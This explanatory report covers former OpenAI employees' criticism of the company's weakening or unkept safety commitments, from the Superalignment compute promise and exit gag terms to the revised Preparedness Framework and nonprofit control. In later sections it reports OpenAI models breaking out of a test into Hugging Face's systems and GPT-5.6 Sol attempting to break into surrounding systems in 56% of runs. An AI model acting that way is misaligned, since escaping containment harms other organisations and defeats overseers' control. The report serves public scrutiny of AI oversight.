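# Former OpenAI employees on OpenAI weakening its safety commitments

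## What had OpenAI promised, and why did former staff begin to speak out in 2024?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. Since 2024, a number of former employees have said publicly that the company is loosening its safety commitments or failing to keep them. Some object that OpenAI rewrote a promise. Others say it left the wording unchanged but didn't do what it had promised, and several add that their contracts kept staff from talking about it. Press reports often treat these complaints as one, but they need different evidence. Anyone can check whether a promise was rewritten by comparing two documents, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether OpenAI kept one. The people who know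 are current and former employees, and until May 2024 many of those who had left were bound by signed agreements not to criticise the company.

### The promises

The oldest promise at issue is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, a short statement of the principles the company would follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead (the merge-and-assist clause).

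In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they set up a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board would control the new company, and that investors and employees could earn only a capped return. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later gave a safety reason for the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that it would give shareholders less reason to chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

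The third promise was about computing power, or "compute", which in practice means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first written rules for testing its models for catastrophic risks and deciding what safeguards they need.

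No law required OpenAI to make these promises, and the company left itself room to change them. It called the Preparedness Framework a "living document" on the first page, and repeated the phrase in 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The nonprofit's control was the firmest of the four commitments, since investors and employees signed agreements that put the duty to the Charter ahead of their own financial stake, but OpenAI still wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". A later restructuring removed the cap on returns while leaving the nonprofit technically in control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company has dropped the merge-and-assist promise from its current principles. So a revision is not in itself a breach, and a critic has to argue that the new terms are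 worse, or that a company with this mission should never have kept the power to rewrite them.

### The departures of spring 2024

Relations between OpenAI's leadership and some of its safety staff were already poor by then. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman came back, and several of the directors who had voted against him left the board, including Sutskever. Helen Toner, another of those directors, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company (quoted in Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*).

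Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He gave a fuller account in June. According to VentureBeat's summary, he had joined in the hope that OpenAI would put more into safety research as its systems grew more capable, but the company never did. He did not say in that account that OpenAI had promised in writing to do so.

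Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in mid-May. Sutskever said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. More people left over the summer, including the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone by August. That figure is one former colleague's count, and it is weaker evidence of why people left than of how many did, since people leave a fast-growing company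 for many reasons.

### What became of the 20%

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it held in July 2023. Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. They said the team relied on its ordinary budget, which the company reset every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra chips researchers can request between budget rounds. The team did publish some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

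Kahn's anonymous sources agreed on the central fact but disagreed about the timing of the shortage. Five said it grew worse after the failed firing of Altman, which left Sutskever without influence. Another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

Whether this broke the promise depends on how the 20% was to be divided over the four years, which one of the sources said the team was never told. It might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had until mid-2027 to deliver, so ten months of little compute would not have broken the promise. But that reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decisions to turn down the team's requests and then disband it.

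Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman in a letter of 22 July whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what share it was spending. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. In a post on X that NDTV reproduced, Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", and he presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before.

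The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so the team had no exclusive claim to the chips. However, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a narrower purpose than the one Altman gave. It was for controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described this as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The promise is much easier to meet if all safety work counts towards the 20%. Altman also restated the commitment in his post without saying how much compute the company had used.

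### The exit papers

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. The reason they feared for their shares had become public only days before.

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests over time, meaning that employees earn it after an agreed period. At most companies, they keep vested equity when they leave. OpenAI gave departing employees a general release containing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May in a report whose central passage Willison (2024) reproduced. The promise lasted for life, and even admitting to having signed it was a breach. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, as could those who signed and later spoke out. The secrecy mattered as much as the money, because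 people reading the news could not tell whether a former employee was content or contractually bound to keep quiet.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose made up at least 85% of everything his family would have owned. He said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. Refusing left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI in public and to tell a reporter that the exit terms existed, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

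Altman answered Piper's report within a day or so. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The following week Vox published leaked company papers, and Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that gave the company this power over equity. The signatures don't prove that the executives had read every clause or knew how the staff who handled departures were using the terms, but they make it hard to argue that junior lawyers had slipped the terms in.

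OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kwon apologised for the distress. As worded, the message also protected Kokotajlo's equity.

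OpenAI could still put pressure on staff who owned shares by shutting them out of tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares. The shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could sell them mainly at these offers, and anyone shut out could not easily sell. The five senators asked Altman to give up that power as well, along with anything else in the contracts that could penalise staff for raising concerns in public.

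### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. Five who had left the company signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

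The signers wrote that the companies knew more than others about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked, and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signers argued that, until governments could supervise the companies effectively, staff were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone outside their company.

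Whistleblower law offered little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and the signers pointed out that many of the risks they worried about "are not yet regulated". If an engineer in 2024 believed that her employer had released a powerful model after too little testing, in most cases the employer would have broken no law, and she would have had little protection if she reported it.

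The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first, a direct response to the exit papers, was that no company should make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had already conceded much of this for its own staff. The second was a verifiably anonymous channel through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. Under the third, companies would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns about risk with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

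The fourth, which went furthest, was that a company should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers attached a condition. Once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first, and they should never release confidential material unnecessarily. Until then, they should stay free to go directly to the public. An employer could fairly object that the letter does not define "adequate" or "failed", so an employee with a grievance would in effect judge both. But the condition does let a company limit that risk by building the channel.

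The letter asked every developer of advanced AI for a right to speak. It did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular promise, and its text names no company outside the list of signatures. It also left open what people would say if they had that right, a question that Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* took up at the time. Individual signers were blunter when speaking for themselves. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the people at OpenAI "are recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. That is a judgement of the company's overall conduct, which no document can confirm or refute.

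Verma and Tiku reported that OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Washington Post the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". In that statement, OpenAI accepted the letter's aim but did not commit to any of the four principles.

### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers also made a much more specific legal complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and in a letter of 1 July they urged its chair, Gary Gensler, to act. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had also signed the open letter in June.

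The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made employees sign away federal whistleblower rights, and they asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review the company's efforts to correct them (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). They also said that staff needed OpenAI's approval before contacting a federal authority (heise online, *OpenAI*). Existing law did apply to this complaint, since the SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. But a ruling in their favour would have fallen well short of what the June letter asked for. It could have stopped OpenAI from obstructing reports to the authorities, but it would not have protected an employee who warned the public about a danger that no law covered.

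Senator Charles Grassley, whose office had passed the whistleblowers' letter to reporters, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date it had set itself. He asked for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had asked OpenAI for permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it.

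## Did the 2025 Preparedness Framework weaken OpenAI's commitments?

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework with a new version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had omitted this from its list of changes. Unlike most of the 2024 complaints, this one is about a written text, so comparing the two versions can settle it. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 criticisms came before the revision and were about the company's conduct in general, so they aren't evidence of what the revision changed.

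Adler was right about both the change and the list. But comparing OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the December 2023 original shows that the revision as a whole is more mixed.

| Point | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Tests "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Tests matched to expected access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | Looser |
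| Persuasion | A tracked risk with four levels | Outside the framework, because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" | Looser |
| Risk levels | Four levels; release only at "medium" or below after safeguards | Two thresholds; release at High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Different, with some parts stricter and some looser |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Looser, with conditions |
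| Who decides | Leadership, subject to the board | Leadership, subject to the board | Same people, fewer procedural checks |

### A model fine-tuned after its first test

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, which can bring out abilities the original model did not show. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards, to see the "worst known case". It also promised to repeat its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change".

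Suppose OpenAI tests a new model, finds it below the High threshold for biological weapons, and offers it to customers only through its own servers. Three months later, the company fine-tunes the model on laboratory protocols and sells the result to drug companies. Under the 2023 text, the first round of tests should have included a version fine-tuned to help with weapons, so OpenAI would already have a rough idea of how capable such training could make the model. OpenAI would also have to test the new product if the extra training might have caused more than a trivial change in its abilities.

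Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can do less in the first round. It still uses the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses a request. But it tailors the rest to the access attackers are likely to have, and the text's only example of fine-tuning for a test is a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further. In the case discussed here, the weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so the company could skip the fine-tuned version.

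A footnote in the framework covers the drug-company product. If a model fell below High, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures barring reason to believe" that their capability has risen significantly. OpenAI therefore needs a reason for suspicion before it does more, and it would usually need tests to find one. The laboratory protocols in the drug company's training data should be reason enough, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that oversees the framework, settles doubtful cases. But less obviously risky training data might not prompt further checks.

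According to press reports, Adler read the new text as requiring tests of fine-tuned versions only for models whose weights OpenAI publishes. That reading is slightly too narrow, because OpenAI gives open weights only as an example. The company also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, and an attacker could pose as a customer to fine-tune a model. Tests matched to expected access should cover that case, but OpenAI decides what access to expect.

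OpenAI has run such tests on at least one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which it fine-tuned for misuse to see whether the model could reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, covers the exercise in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days.

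### Was the change quiet?

OpenAI's list of twelve changes doesn't include dropping the general promise to test fine-tuned versions. The closest entry is "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", meaning the methods testers use to draw out what a model can do, which a reader would take for a clarification. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, compared the two versions in detail and warned readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete. OpenAI published the new wording, so it didn't conceal the change, but readers could find it only by comparing the two texts.

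Adler's full view was milder than his best-known sentence. He told his followers that he was "overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated" and that OpenAI did not strictly have to do the work, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary. He also thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

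Adler had reason to question whether OpenAI was following the old rule. In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he called OpenAI's promise to test specially trained versions "truly laudable" and said that no other company had made such a promise. But after reading the public reports, he could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. If it wasn't, the 2025 revision brought the rule closer to what OpenAI was already doing, and breaking the earlier promise is a more serious complaint than revising the rule.

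OpenAI gave no reason for this particular change. It did explain that it now releases improved models more often, sometimes without much new training, and so needs automated tests that can keep pace, with slower expert studies to check them. Preparing a dangerous version of every model would plausibly make it harder to keep pace, and OpenAI could easily have said so in the list.

### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model High if it could match the influence of "a country-wide change agent" and Critical if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. The 2025 framework leaves out persuasion because OpenAI concluded that it did not meet all five criteria for inclusion: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.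 OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

To limit the risks of persuasion, OpenAI now relies on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Much of that work happens after release, whereas the old framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model rated High for persuasion until safeguards had reduced the risk. OpenAI announced this change in its list of changes and its blog post, so the criticism that it acted quietly does not apply here.

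A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the decision seemed reasonable, because persuasion is a vague category and hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Mowshowitz objected to the criterion itself, arguing that people can remedy a harm only if they want to, and a sufficiently persuasive system could talk them out of wanting to. His argument is strongest for persuasion at the Critical level that OpenAI described in 2023, and weaker for ordinary election propaganda, which opponents and journalists can answer.

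### From four risk levels to two thresholds

The 2023 framework had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

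Goldman and Kahn overstated the difference when they presented this as a new willingness to release high-risk models. OpenAI could already release a highly capable model once safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the new version, concluded that this part was "not a functional change".

OpenAI did change how it shows that its safeguards work. It used to promise to repeat the same tests on the protected model and get a medium score. In 2025 it called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a written report on each safeguard for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. There is a good argument for the change, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may pass a test and still answer a cleverer questioner. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a committee's judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

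OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised it for AI research. A model used to count as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Now it only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the stricter rules apply sooner. In 2023, a model that could do AI research fully autonomously was Critical, but in 2025 it had to be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Mowshowitz pointed out that by the time OpenAI could confirm such a speedup, its models would have advanced by at least three generations.

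The 2025 framework is most clearly stricter about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model that reaches High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called this "much better" than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but called the framework as a whole "totally inadequate".

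### The adjustment clause

Unlike the 2023 version, the 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

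Much of the criticism dealt with OpenAI's permission to adjust its requirements, without the conditions attached to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" and gives the conditions in the next sentence. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone".

Mowshowitz partly defended the clause, arguing that one company's caution achieves less once a dangerous ability is available without protection, and that a public acknowledgement would draw attention to the company that had behaved badly. He would also have required OpenAI to name that company and let a trusted third party compare the safeguards, since otherwise two developers could each accuse the other of recklessness. The clause's main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions. Being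 "more protective" is also a very low standard if a rival has almost no safeguards.

### Who decides

In both versions, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot "filibuster", and the board can overrule the leadership. The 2025 version therefore did not take a veto away from Adler's former colleagues on the safety teams, who had never had one.

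The 2025 framework dropped some procedural requirements. Under the 2023 version, anyone proposing a change to the framework had to submit the evidence for and against it. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would report every month to the board as well as to management, and independent auditors would check the results. The 2025 version requires only that the advisory group review proposed changes and make a recommendation. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them, and it has replaced its yearly safety drills with continuous testing. But it added a promise to investigate any employee's report that the company has broken the framework.

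### How OpenAI applied the rules

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as the new framework, without a system card, which is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. When CyberScoop asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to the passage that limits the framework to releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold".

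In its own tests, the security firm SplxAI set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser and found, over more than 1,000 simulated cases, that it was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. These failures are far less serious than the harms the framework covers, so they do not prove a breach, but they suggest that a safety report would have been useful to customers.

The problem predates the new wording. In February 2025, under the old framework, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks before publishing its system card. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to Goldman and Kahn that developers were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety tests of powerful new models. Adler returned to the subject of evidence that October in a New York Times essay, asking OpenAI to show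 the public proof of its safety claims. His request applies whether the framework is strict or loose, because neither kind is worth much if outsiders can't see the results.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned the one part of the framework that OpenAI had clearly tightened. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the company had used it without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only when the cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the exchange.

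The text better supports the critics. In the entry for High cyber capability, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk. The next column lists what OpenAI must do, and it requires misalignment safeguards without that condition. OpenAI's best answer is that an appendix accepts a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe. But that is a way to meet the requirement, and the company had argued that the requirement did not apply.

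### Astra and the promised rewrite

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say at the time whether they had. It later said that it had assessed one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

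The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the leaders for each type of risk all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both accounts have different people leading the work on different risks, but they differ on whether a single team still exists. Under the 2023 framework, breaking up the team would have removed the people responsible for the monthly reports and risk ratings. The 2025 version doesn't assign duties to a Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI could disband the team without breaking a written rule.

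On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. The pause is the best evidence that the framework can constrain OpenAI even when that slows its development.

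The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company thought this was safe. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when it could have worked on its assigned task, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse roughly one forbidden request in twelve, leaving OpenAI's other filters and monitors to catch it.

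It is hard to judge whether the release met the framework, because the framework has no detailed standard for Critical models. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model", but it didn't. When it rated Astra, it was still using the 2025 definition of Critical. It had settled on the safeguards over the preceding weeks and then judged for itself that they were sufficient. OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, but the purpose of that expectation was to prevent this situation.

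OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, says the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so former staff cannot compare it with the old one.

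### Revising the rules in the open

A company has good reasons to keep the power to revise rules like these. In 2023 OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and said it would refine them as research advanced. If nobody could have changed the framework, it would still have included the safeguard tests that OpenAI later found to be flawed, and it would not have required protection against misaligned models in internal use. Adler accepted this too, which is why he could both welcome and criticise the update on the same day.

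His complaint was about how OpenAI made the change, and OpenAI could easily address it by announcing each weakening and giving the reason. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had learned something or given in to commercial pressure. Bogen worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them, and only a stated reason can settle that worry. Mowshowitz doubted that even explaining the changes would be enough, because leaders who can rewrite the rules can also remove any rule that gets in their way.

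Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers that make a material change to their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Had the law applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have met the first requirement by publishing the new text. But its list of changes didn't mention that it had dropped the fine-tuning tests, so the list would have been a poor justification if that change counted as material.

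However, the law may not cover every future change to the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the Californian and European rules, while saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. If SB 53 applies only to the new document, OpenAI may have to justify changes to the Preparedness Framework only when they also change that document.

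## Why did former staff want the nonprofit to keep control, and what came of it?

OpenAI's leaders could rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but they still answered to the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the board's control. OpenAI would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas like health care, education and science. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to consider their arguments in support of his case.

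### The brief

They made their argument in an amicus brief, a filing by people outside a lawsuit who offer to help the court. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists the twelve. Four of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The other eight were Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Steven Adler, Jeffrey Wu, Gretchen Krueger, Neil Chowdhury, Girish Sastry and Richard Ngo. Most of them had worked on safety or policy.

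Their argument starts with the allegation that OpenAI used nonprofit control to attract candidates who worried about AI safety, and that some turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of it, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) recounts their claim that Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. Altman made a similar point publicly in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

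The signers wanted the nonprofit to keep control because honoring some of OpenAI's promises would cost investors money. The clearest example is the merge-and-assist clause, the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. The Charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If a careful rival reached that point while OpenAI was a year behind, OpenAI would have to give up its own attempt and lend the rival its researchers and chips, and its investors could lose most of their money. A board whose legal duty is to the public could order this, but directors who answer to shareholders would find it very hard to do so. The signers wrote that under the new plan OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the clause.

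They expected shareholders to push a company that had fallen behind to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They concluded that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", according to the filing as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*.

This is a prediction about incentives, and it doesn't show that OpenAI had already cut corners. It also depends on the board being able to use its power. The board had lost its one open fight with management, when it fired Altman in November 2023 and most of the staff revolted. Markov's own declaration, which Lessig filed with the brief, further weakens the case for keeping the board in control. He accused Altman of lying to employees about the exit terms and called the Charter "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people "while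 providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". If he is right that the Charter never restrained the company, OpenAI would lose little by removing the board responsible for enforcing it. The best answer is that a weak board can grow stronger, but only if it keeps its legal powers.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. Both statements could be true under the plan the signers opposed, since the nonprofit would have survived as a shareholder and charity. OpenAI did not answer their objection that the nonprofit would lose control.

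In her order on the motions to dismiss Musk's case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused permission to file the brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. At that stage a judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if his allegations were true, so extra facts from other people are of little use. She therefore did not rule on whether the twelve were right, and the court never tested their account, apart from the part that Campbell later gave as a witness.

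### The letter to the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were in a better position than the judge to act on the same argument because they supervise charities and OpenAI needed their approval. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment. On 23 April 2025, in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), more than 30 experts and campaigners asked both officials to stop the plan.

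Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees among the signers. Five of them, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry, had also signed the brief. The other four were Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Page Hedley, whose name comes first on the letter, lists time at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, which would make ten.

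The signers explained that as long as the nonprofit ran OpenAI, its directors owed a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce in court. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue the directors for misjudging the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The signers therefore did not think any sale price could make up for the loss of control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

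OpenAI argued that it needed money and staff, and that its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. Some investors had reserved the right to take their money back if the company did not simplify its structure. The signers replied that this might explain why OpenAI wanted to drop the cap on returns, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control.

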